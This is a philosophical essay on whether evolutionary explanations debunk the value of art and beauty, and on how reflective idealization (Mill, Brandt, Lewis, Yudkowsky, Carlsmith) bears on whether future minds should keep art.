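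The philosopher Louise Hanson finds an ambiguity in the word "explains". If an orchestra hires only people who love Brahms, its hiring policy explains why the orchestra is full of Brahms lovers, but not why the second cellist loves Brahms. Hanson argues in *The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* that the claim that evolution explains our moral beliefs is plausibly true in the first sense but does nothing to undermine them, while in the second sense it would undermine them but is false. Arjomand (2026), in *Quantification, Predication, and Epistemic Defeat*, disagrees, arguing that natural selection is part of the causal story of why each individual has her moral beliefs. Inheritance gives this reply some support, because the cellist got her genes from ancestors whom selection had filtered, whereas she didn't get her taste from the hiring policy.

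### Where the debunking stops

If an evolutionary origin discredits the love of beauty, it should also discredit the belief that pain is bad. Selection explains the concern with pleasure and pain at least as well as it explains taste. Animals that did not mind being burned would soon have died out, whereas researchers still argue about what purpose music served. Anyone who uses the evolutionary argument against beauty to claim that Bostrom's contented workers have lost nothing would therefore also have reason to doubt that their happiness is good.

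Kahane makes this objection to moral philosophers who use evolution against other people's intuitions. Peter Singer, for example, thinks evolution can explain why people favour their own families but cannot explain the utilitarian concern for everyone's welfare, so only the favouritism is suspect. Kahane imagines a man who spends his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard. A critic tells him that his backyard is nothing special and that he ought to count all the grass in the world. If counting grass is pointless, counting more is no improvement. Likewise, if evolution discredits caring about one's family, extending that care to everyone does not justify it.

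Applied consistently, the argument from evolutionary origins leaves every value unsupported. The belief that efficiency matters would be as unsupported as the belief that music matters, so the argument would give nobody a reason to close concert halls.

Some critics think an argument this broad must defeat itself. Nguyen, in *Debunking Taste*, credits the philosopher Katia Vavova with the most powerful version of the objection. Selection also shaped human reasoning, so if being shaped by selection were enough to discredit a faculty, the reasoning behind the argument would be discredited too. In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova says the debunker starts from the idea that evolution shaped our values just as it shaped our eyes and ears. The debunker can answer that eyes had to be accurate to be useful. Kahane also assumes this, and Street gives the example of an animal that fails to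 notice a fire. There is no obvious reason why values had to be accurate to be useful. An argument confined to taste is also less likely to defeat itself, because its premises do not rely on taste.

The value of enjoying music is harder to debunk than the judgement that the music is beautiful. Pain seems bad largely because of how it feels to the sufferer, whatever she believes about its badness. Similarly, a concert can be good for a listener who has no grounds for thinking that the music is beautiful. If the argument doesn't also debunk the value of pleasure, hedonists still have a reason to hold concerts. The argument would undermine more of what Moore valued in the experience, because he thought the best part was an appropriate response to something that really was beautiful.

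### Godshatter

Another reply is that values do not have to be judged by their origins. In "Thou Art Godshatter" (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky observes that natural selection favors only the genes that leave the most copies, yet it did not produce people who care about copying their genes. Our ancestors knew nothing about genes, so selection gave them many separate desires that happened to spread genes in the conditions of the time. People want sweet food, friends, sex and beautiful things for their own sake, and they use contraception without feeling that they have defeated the purpose of their lives. The title compares these desires to fragments left by a god with a single aim.

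On this account, even if music evolved to attract mates, it does not follow that music is worth having only while it does so. That inference confuses what caused a desire with what the desire is for.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks evolution has revealed art's true purpose, but it does not answer Street, who asks how realists could know which of their values are true. It suits a subjectivist best. The same argument would also protect the tendency to favour one's own group, another of the fragments, which many people who have it would prefer to lose. To keep the love of beauty and reject that tendency, people need some other test, such as whether they still endorse a desire after thinking it over.

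Descendants could also reply that the origin of their love for something is no objection to it. If someone told Bostrom's workers that they loved their labour only because workers who loved it had won more contracts, the workers could give this answer, just as a music lover would. The reply lets people who already care about beauty go on caring about it, but it gives them no argument against successors who care about something else.

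### Originals, copies and ashes

More modestly, learning what caused an aesthetic response can show people what they were responding to. Nguyen used to find diamonds beautiful. He then learned that the diamond industry had run an advertising campaign linking them with lasting love and social status, and became convinced that the beauty he saw came from those associations. He concluded that he should not spend his money on a diamond ring. This kind of discovery can matter to both realists and subjectivists, because it does not depend on any view about what beauty is.

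Kevin Simler and the economist Robin Hanson suspect that much of the admiration for art is like this. In the chapter on art in *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), they distinguish a work's intrinsic properties, which a viewer can perceive in the work, from extrinsic ones, such as who made it and how hard it was to make. They argue that people care about the extrinsic properties because art shows off the artist's abilities. For instance, when photography made accurate likenesses easy to make, realistic paintings became less impressive, although they still looked the same.

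Simler and Hanson support this with a survey that the philosopher Jesse Prinz carried out with Angelika Seidel and described in his essay "How Wonder Works" (2013). Prinz and Seidel asked people to imagine that a fire had destroyed the *Mona Lisa*, and that they could see either its ashes or a perfect copy. A large majority chose the ashes.

The result does not show that people never cared how the painting looked. Most of them already knew its appearance from reproductions, so another copy would have offered little new. The ashes would at least be a relic of a famous object, like a burnt beam from a cathedral, and people can want to see a relic without finding it beautiful. A better test would offer people a choice between the original and a copy of a painting they had never seen.

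George Newman and Paul Bloom tested originals and copies more systematically in *Art and Authenticity* (2012). In five experiments, people read about an original object and a duplicate and judged what they were worth. The experiments varied the kind of object, such as a painting or a piece of furniture, and the story of how the original and the duplicate came to exist. The results supported two explanations of why original art is worth more: people treat it as the record of a unique creative act, and they value the artist's physical contact with it. These were judgements about imaginary cases, and mostly about value, so they do not show that a copy gives less pleasure to someone standing in front of it.

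Forgeries raise the same question in real life. In 1937 the art historian Abraham Bredius hailed a newly discovered *Supper at Emmaus* as a masterpiece by Vermeer. In 1945 Han van Meegeren confessed to painting it, and its reputation collapsed, although the picture had not changed. Its admirers had learned something about the work, so their change of mind doesn't prove the cynic's view that they had only ever loved the name. Vermeer's way of painting light was an achievement in the seventeenth century, whereas van Meegeren had Vermeer's pictures to imitate. Some admirers may also have looked again and noticed weaknesses they had excused. Nguyen reports that when a debunking argument changes what he feels about a film, it has usually made him see something more in the film itself.

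Learning that admiration depends on something invisible does not always discredit it. Someone who learns that she admires a carving partly for the skill it took can go on admiring it, because skill is a reasonable thing to admire. If she learns that she likes it because a duke once owned it, she may feel foolish. Rarity is somewhere in between, since the last performance of a dying song is precious to many people, but a limited edition is often only expensive. Such discoveries can justify or discredit admiration only case by case, so they could not show that all of it was a mistake.

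Whether descendants would need to keep original paintings also depends on why people value them. If descendants could copy any painting atom by atom, they would not need an original Rembrandt to preserve what people value in its appearance. They would still need it to preserve the contact with Rembrandt's hand that people value, but descendants who had never cared about such contact might reasonably let the original go.

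### Tastes that do not give way

Many tastes persist even after people accept an argument that debunks them. A friend of Nguyen's, a social justice activist, traced her dislike of rap to her upbringing by racist parents in an all-white community. She accepted this explanation, but rap still sounded ugly and hostile to her. Nguyen calls this "phenomenal resistance". He argues that people can override their feelings when it comes to moral beliefs. A man who grew up believing that women should obey men can reject that belief and act on his new view while the old feeling lingers. But someone choosing music for a long drive has little to go on except what she enjoys.

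A taste's resistance to argument does not prove that the taste is sound, since the friend's dislike of rap was resistant too. But it does mean that an evolutionary account of music is unlikely to make people stop listening to it. People who could redesign themselves or their successors, however, could act on the argument by removing the taste, and with it the feeling that made the argument hard to accept.

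Nguyen prefers to use debunking explanations to question what people dismiss rather than what they love. Critics often say that opera lovers are only marking their social class, and that lovers of superhero films have been trained by corporations that profit from simple products. If both explanations discredit what people love, little beauty remains. They may instead discredit what people dismiss, which would give the opera lover a reason to try rap and the film lover a reason to try something difficult. Nguyen thinks overly narrow tastes are likely even without these influences, because people who consider a kind of art worthless will not spend the time needed to find what is good in it. After he noticed that nearly all his books and records were by white artists, he kept his love of Dostoevsky and Beethoven and came to love hip-hop as well.

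Nguyen is writing about class and culture, but the reasoning also applies to evolution. Humans hear a limited range of pitches and remember short patterns more easily. These limits reflect what was useful to our ancestors, so they are poor evidence about what can be beautiful. A person bored by a year-long pattern of radio waves has learned little about whether the pattern is good. But this gives us no reason to assume that the alien artists' work is beautiful.

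## What people would keep after reflection

Suppose a woman who loves string quartets becomes convinced that Miller is right and art began as courtship display. She still has to decide whether to keep her taste for them. She could ask what she would want if she were better informed, thought more clearly and had time to consider. Philosophers call this idealizing her values. Idealizing lets subjectivists say that people can be wrong about their own good. As the philosopher Dale Dorsey explains, their theories often define a person's good as what she would desire with full information or full experience, even if she doesn't desire it now.

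There are several ways to idealize a person's values, and they do not all give the quartet lover the same answer.

### Judges who know both pleasures

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed a test for comparing two pleasures. If all or almost all people who have experienced both prefer one, leaving aside any feeling that they ought to, that one is more desirable. If they would not give it up for any amount of the other, it is also better in quality.

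The courtship theory makes little difference to this test. The quartet lover has also known good food, gossip and success at work, and learning why her ancestors sang doesn't take that experience away. The theory could change her verdict only by changing her pleasure in the music, for example if slow movements began to remind her of mating displays.

Charles Darwin knew life both with and without a love of art. In the autobiography he wrote in 1876, he recalls that until about thirty he took great pleasure in Milton, Byron and Wordsworth. As a student at Cambridge he timed his walks to hear the anthem in King's College Chapel, which sometimes sent shivers down his back. By his sixties, he wrote, his mind had become "a kind of machine for grinding general laws out of large collections of facts". He could not bear to read a line of poetry, he found Shakespeare so dull that it nauseated him,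 and music mostly set him thinking about his work. He still enjoyed scenery a little, and novels a great deal if they ended happily.

Darwin called this a loss of happiness and thought it might also have harmed his intellect and, more probably, his moral character. He said that if he could live his life again, he would make a rule of reading some poetry and listening to some music at least once a week.

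Darwin's testimony supports Mill, but it is hard to know how much weight to give it. He remembered his delight in poetry but could no longer feel it, so he was comparing a present pleasure with a memory. He also called the lost tastes "higher", as most educated Victorians would have done, and Mill's judges are supposed to ignore that kind of social pressure. People who lose a taste and don't miss it also have less reason to write about it.

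Mill expected losses like Darwin's. He compared the capacity for nobler feelings to a tender plant that dies easily if nobody feeds it, and he thought many people who choose lower pleasures have lost the ability to enjoy higher ones. This makes his test hard to refute, because a defender can say that anyone who gives up opera for television has lost the ability to enjoy opera. The test also can't be used to compare human art with the alien artists' work. Their audiences have never enjoyed a quartet and no human has enjoyed a year-long pattern of radio waves, so nobody is qualified to judge between them.

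### Desires that survive the facts

The philosopher Richard Brandt wanted to test desires using only facts and logic. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he described "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when it could affect what she wants. Nobody may sway her with praise, threats or rewards. A desire is rational if it would survive this process. Brandt thought desires would probably fade if they rested on false beliefs or came from one untypical experience.

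The quartet lover would have to picture her ancestors singing to win mates when she bought a ticket and again when the players sat down. She would probably still enjoy the music, since her enjoyment never depended on a belief about what music is for. She might stop wanting to sit in the front row if that wish depended on believing that people admire her for it and she saw how few of them notice.

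But picturing something vividly and repeatedly can change a desire without correcting any mistake. The philosopher Allan Gibbard objected that if he kept vividly in mind how people's bodies digest food, he might never want to dine in company again. That would not show that his enjoyment of such meals had been irrational. Similarly, picturing rutting stags during every quartet for a month might permanently put the listener off quartets.

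Mill's *Autobiography* (1873) describes how reflection of this sort can go wrong. In the autumn of 1826, aged 20, Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about at once. He realised he would not, and sank into a long depression. He blamed his education for training him to analyse everything, because he thought analysis wears away any feeling that depends only on an association between ideas.

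Poetry helped Mill recover. He first read Wordsworth in 1828 and found that the poems expressed the feelings beauty arouses, as well as describing beautiful things. He wrote that he seemed to learn from them what the lasting sources of happiness would be once the greater evils of life were gone. His friend John Roebuck thought cultivating such feelings only cultivated illusions. Mill replied that he could feel the beauty of a cloud at sunset intensely and still know that it was water vapour obeying physical laws.

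That reply also applies to the quartet lover. Mill's history shows how much the result of Brandt's test depends on when reflection stops. If Mill had stopped reflecting in the winter of 1826, he would have concluded that he cared about almost nothing. Two years later he cared about both poetry and reform. Brandt could answer that only the completed process counts, but then he needs a way to tell when it is complete.

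### Wanting to want

Darwin had stopped desiring poetry, but he wished he still desired it. In "Dispositional Theories of Value" (1989), the philosopher David Lewis thought that people value what they desire to desire. On this view, Darwin still valued poetry. A heroin addict who craves the drug but wants to be rid of the craving desires heroin without valuing it. Lewis proposed that something is a value if we would desire to desire it after imagining it as fully as possible.

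Under Lewis's test, the quartet lover considers whether she wants to go on loving quartets. She may well want to, just as a parent who learns why evolution favours parental love would not usually wish to stop loving her children. She may also find that she envies people with better seats and would prefer not to. Lewis's test can therefore separate the love of music from the rivalry around it. Brandt's test might leave the envy in place, if it persisted once she knew the facts.

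A safety pact lets an upload's copy undo a change to the upload's mind, which would give wishes of this kind some practical effect. Bostrom suggests studying how such pacts relate to theories like Lewis's.

But it isn't obvious why the desire about a desire should take priority. A man who loves dancing may have picked up the belief that dancing is shameful and wish he didn't enjoy it. Fully imagining a life of dancing might or might not end that wish. Lewis also accepted that what counts as a value depends on who "we" are, and that people could have been disposed to value seasickness and petty sleaze. Bostrom's contented workers might imagine music as fully as they could and still not want to want it.

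### Growing up together

People also change their values by talking to one another, which a test for one person leaves out. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) tried to include this in a procedure for all of humanity, which he proposed as the starting goal of a powerful AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had matured further together. It would act only where these wishes agreed.

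Yudkowsky's simplest example is a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. Learning the origin of music is different from learning where the diamond is, because even if music evolved to attract mates, the quartet lover wasn't listening in order to find one. Yudkowsky denies that explaining what people care about makes it less valuable, and he does so again in his later essay "Thou Art Godshatter".

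Three measures indicate how far to trust the procedure. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the improved wish to the person as she is now. A wish to hear more quartets has little distance, but a wish for the alien artists' radio waves has so much that she would find it incomprehensible. Spread is how unpredictable the wish is. Muddle is how far the wish contradicts itself, as it would if she were bored with music and indignant without it.

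Yudkowsky suggests that distance and spread should weaken a "yes" more than a "no". Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody now could follow. He thinks this would not justify filling everyone's life with cheesecake, but would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. By the same reasoning, uncertain support for art would justify blocking a plan to abolish it, but not devoting galaxies to it. A strong preference held by 10% of people might also outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%, so a passionate minority of music lovers could count for more than an indifferent majority.

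Later in the same paper, he decided that these rules should probably not be part of the starting procedure, because they could make that procedure too hard to replace with a better one.

### The same facts in a different order

All four procedures assume that reflection leads to a definite result. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questioned this in 2021 with the example of an altruist who learns that reading a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or bad logic, would turn her into an egoist. She can regard the egoist she would become as better informed or as brainwashed, and the facts do not determine which view is right.

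The order of even harmless experiences can affect what a person ends up liking. The listener described earlier moved from folk songs, at 0 on a scale of harmony, to a city full of jazz, at 4, and each piece moved her taste halfway towards itself. If she starts at 0, her taste ends at 2 when she hears a folk song and then a jazz piece, but at 1 when she hears them in the reverse order. More listening would not remove the difference, because under this rule the latest piece always counts for half. Order would not matter if her taste were the plain average of everything she has heard, but human taste may not work that way.

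Asking which order she would prefer may not tell her which is right, because her present preferences could be mistaken, and she was reflecting to correct them. If she consults her improved preferences instead, she needs to know how to improve them. Carlsmith points out that a person's approval of a procedure after going through it isn't enough to justify it either, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips might be grateful for the brainwashing. For the same reason, if descendants lost all interest in art and approved of the loss, their approval would be weak evidence that the loss was good.

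Yudkowsky leaves open whether different reasonable starting points would lead to the same conclusions. Carlsmith is more doubtful, but he notes that a person's possible selves could disagree about a lot and still rule some things out. For example, few of his own possible selves would devote themselves to eating bricks. The quartet lover's possible selves might disagree about jazz but agree that a world without music would be worse. Carlsmith thinks she can treat them as advisers where they disagree, but she has to choose which to listen to.

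### Whether a new taste makes a new person

The quartet lover might give less weight to an adviser she no longer recognised as herself. In *The Aesthetic Self*, Fingerhut, Gomez-Lavin and colleagues (2021) tested whether people think a change of taste would make them someone else. In four studies, German adults each imagined one change and rated the result from 1 (still very much the same person) to 7 (not the same person at all).

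The first study covered ten changes and had 359 participants. Switching from classical music to pop scored 3.81 on average, compared with 4.12 for a believer becoming an atheist, 3.30 for switching from a liberal to a conservative party, and 2.48 for switching from spicy to mild food. The difference between music and food was statistically significant, but the difference between music and taking up hiking or video games (3.46) was not.

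In the second study, 364 people imagined moving between musical genres, which Fingerhut and colleagues had mapped using a separate group's ratings of how similar they were. The short move from country to folk had a median score of 2 for its effect on identity, while five longer moves had medians of 4 or 5. Distance on the map correlated with the average effect on identity at 0.83, but that figure is rough because there were only six moves.

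A third study, of 237 people, added visual art. A change from liking traditional art to liking abstract art averaged 4.12, compared with 2.83 for changes in food. These participants did not care much about art, rating its importance at 3.61 out of 7.

The fourth study, of 305 people, is the most relevant to minds without art, because participants imagined going from indifference to enthusiasm. They rated how changed a person would seem at 4.65 for coming to care about beauty, 4.60 for art and 4.40 for music. Someone who now wanted to listen to music all the time (4.17) seemed almost as changed as someone who dedicated her life to playing it (4.60), and the difference was not significant.

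So people seem to regard their taste in the arts as a fairly important part of who they are. But the fourth study was about gaining an interest, while descendants might lose one. In an earlier study, other researchers asked people about losing the ability to appreciate art and found little effect on identity. Fingerhut and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the participants compared art directly with morality. These are also judgements about imaginary changes. Darwin did lose most of his taste for the arts, and he still wrote about his younger self as "I". Becoming a different person is also not always bad. Many people who converted to a religion or left one are glad they did.

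### Whether minds without art would choose it

People may want to keep art only because they already have it. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) define "status quo bias" as an inappropriate preference for the way things already are. They cite a survey in which Californian electricity customers, some with reliable service and others with frequent failures, chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% of those with reliable service preferred what they had, and only 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3% preferred to keep it and 5.8% chose the reliable service.

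Bostrom and Ord suggest checking for this bias by considering the opposite change. Someone who thinks it would be bad for people to live longer should ask whether it would be good for them to die sooner. If she thinks both would be bad, she needs a reason to believe that the present lifespan is the best one. If a quantity could take many values and only a few of them are better than their neighbours, it would be surprising for the actual value to be one of those few, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong entry on the *reversal test*.

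The test applies to how strongly people respond to beauty. If people think a weaker response would be bad, we can ask whether they think a stronger one would be bad too. Many people would welcome a stronger response, just as they welcome learning to hear more in a quartet, so the test gives no reason to suspect them of bias. Those who think the present strength is exactly right have more to explain, because selection set it by its effects on reproduction and not by how much good it did. They might answer that a much stronger response would crowd out other things, for example if drivers kept stopping to look at sunsets.

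Bostrom and Ord's second version, the double reversal test, can be adapted to art. Suppose a chemical in the water makes everyone so sensitive to beauty that they cannot work, and people take a lasting treatment that restores their normal sensitivity. Years later the chemical disappears, and the treatment leaves them only half as responsive to beauty as people are today. If they would then want to undo the treatment, their preference for today's level cannot be a mere preference for the status quo, because the status quo is now the lower level.

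It is harder to predict what minds that had never known art would choose. Suppose someone offered Bostrom's workers the ability to enjoy music. If "fully informed" means only that they have read all the facts, they might well refuse. They would read that music takes up hours of people's time, makes them cry and may have begun as a way to attract mates, which the workers don't need. But we would learn little from their refusal about what they were missing, just as we would learn little from a human's refusal to spend her evenings enjoying magnetic fields.

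If being "fully informed" includes having tried music, they might well accept it, but someone who had tried heroin might accept heroin too. A fairer trial would give them music for a year, take it away, and let them choose while they remembered it but no longer felt its pull. Darwin went through something similar by accident when he lost his enjoyment of music in old age, and he wanted it back. People with musical anhedonia could give better evidence, since most of them have never known what they would be gaining. Researchers could ask whether they would accept a safe treatment and, if one existed, whether those who took it were glad they had.

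### Keeping art, or only the enjoyment of it

People might conclude that art should stay as it is, including the rivalry. The best argument for this is that nobody knows which parts of art could be removed without damaging the rest. If Miller is right, the wish to impress people helped produce most of the skill that audiences enjoy. A composer who did not care whether she surpassed her teachers might stop revising sooner. Losses can also be hard to reverse. Darwin lost his pleasure in poetry, and it did not return when he tried reading it again.

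People might instead choose to keep the enjoyment of art and drop the rivalry. The quartet lover might choose this under Lewis's test, since she wants to love quartets but does not want to envy people. Bostrom's doubts about fashion also support this choice.

But enjoyment might not last long without people striving to make new things. As a young man, Mill tormented himself with the thought that music would run out. He reasoned that the octave has a limited number of notes, that only a few of their combinations are beautiful, and that composers must already have found most of those. He later compared himself to the philosophers in *Gulliver's Travels* who feared that the sun would burn out.

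Arithmetic supports the older Mill. A tune of 64 notes with eight possible pitches for each can take about 6 × 10^57 forms. Even if only one in 10^36 were beautiful, there would be about 6 × 10^21 beautiful tunes. Many would sound alike, and a listener may tire of the style before she tires of the tunes. Still, people would probably stop composing before they ran out of new music to write.

Composers without rivals might still compose, just as some people write poems they never show anyone. The second verdict is attractive if love of the work can replace ambition. Otherwise, it would leave descendants with old recordings and no new music.

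### Accepting the loss

A third verdict is that losing art is acceptable if descendants have enough other good things. Mill's crisis and Darwin's regret make this hard to accept, but Darwin's later life is also some of the best evidence for it. He had his family, his friends, the novels he enjoyed and some of the most important scientific work anyone has done. He thought he would have been happier with poetry in his life, but he did not say his life had been bad.

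Most people also live without most kinds of art. Someone who has never seen a Noh play does not usually feel deprived, and many of the participants who rated visual art low in importance presumably live well. If descendants had deep friendships, delighted in discoveries and loved where they lived, a reflective person could reasonably think their future worth having. She might accept it more readily than the long decline to muzak that Parfit feared, because the other best things in life would remain.

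The argument works less well for Bostrom's workers, who would have lost friendship and curiosity as well as music. Competition that could strip away art might also strip away whatever was supposed to replace it, so anyone who accepts the loss of art should check whether the other goods are safer. Friendship may be safer where agents need allies, but a love of landscapes may be in as much danger as a love of music.

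### Leaving it to the descendants

The last verdict is that descendants should decide for themselves. They will know more than people do now, and only they will have experienced whatever they enjoy in place of art. Robin Hanson, who calls the present a "dream time", has long argued for tolerating descendants with different values.

Hanson argues partly from history. Foragers would have disliked many of the values of farmers, and medieval farmers would probably have been appalled by those of modern city-dwellers. Few people today wish their ancestors had been able to stop these changes. If each generation had fixed its values for good, nobody now alive would have been free to form their own. Hanson also thinks people should care more about sharing laws with their descendants than about sharing values. People trade peacefully with foreigners whose tastes they find absurd, as long as both sides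 keep their agreements. Controlling the values of distant descendants might require a government far more powerful than any that now exists, and Hanson fears such a government more than strange descendants. He also thinks lives near subsistence could be well worth living, since poor people throughout history have loved, joked and sung.

According to Carlsmith, Hanson accuses people who worry about AI of treating AI systems as outsiders and of wanting too much control over the values that will steer the future. Carlsmith finds parts of this implausible but thinks Hanson has identified a real discomfort. In a later essay in the same series, Carlsmith says that tolerance and pluralism are among our own values. So a person who reflected on everything she cared about would find some reason, even by her own standards alone, to leave room for descendants unlike herself.

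The historical argument is weaker for art than for most other values. Foragers, farmers and city-dwellers all sang, though they disagreed about gods, property and marriage. People today can easily accept their ancestors' defeats partly because so much survived. Nobody has yet had to decide whether to tolerate successors with no music. Hanson could reply that earlier generations lost things they considered just as precious, such as ancestor worship, and that their descendants do not miss those things. But not missing something is weak evidence that losing it did no harm, and so is approving of the loss, as the descendants who lost their interest in art do.

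Deferring to descendants would be more reasonable if they had a real choice. They would need working copies of old music, some minds able to enjoy it, and enough spare time to try it without being ruined by a competitor. A person who wanted to respect their decision would have a reason to preserve art until they could decide. She would also have to distinguish their decision from the effects of the competition that shaped them. She could respect a community's decision to give up music if it had tried music for a generation and was rich and secure when it stopped. But if its members gave up music because those who kept it went bankrupt, nobody would have decided that music was not worth having.

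### What art is worth giving up

All of these verdicts depend on what people would have to give up to keep art. Suppose someone gives human extinction a value of 0, a lasting future with art a value of 1, and an equally happy future without art a value of 0.9. If she judges gambles by their average outcome, she should be willing to accept almost a 10% risk of extinction for a chance at the future with art, rather than a guaranteed future without it. Many people who were comfortable with 0.9 would refuse that gamble. They might then decide that the future without art is worth 0.99, or that the deaths involved deserve extra weight.

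Real policies would offer less, because they could only change the chance that art survives. If a policy raised that chance from 50% to 60%, the same person should accept at most about a 1% extra risk of extinction. If she valued the future without art at 0.99, she should accept only about 0.1%. So even someone who loved art a great deal should accept only a small extra risk of extinction to preserve it.

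Bostrom's goal is to maximise the total resources of eudaemonic agents, or at least to keep that total from falling to zero. Under either aim, art lovers could accept a smaller share of a larger economy. They would have more if they owned 40% of an economy worth 1,000 than if they owned all of one worth 100, even if useful machines that feel nothing owned the rest. The larger economy is better for them as long as the machines never take their 40%. If they had to slow growth to make sure of that, someone who wanted only a secure place for music would agree sooner than someone who wanted as much music as possible.

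If Darwin's weekly rule meant two hours of poetry and music, it would take up about 1.8% of a week with 112 waking hours. A person with any surplus would hardly notice, and after reading his autobiography she might think the time well spent. On the rats' island, however, a 1.8% disadvantage would reduce art-makers from nearly the whole population to half of it in about 511 generations. Nobody would fall behind if everyone gave up the same two hours. The time a reflective person could give to art without losing ground therefore depends on whether her competitors would agree to give as much.
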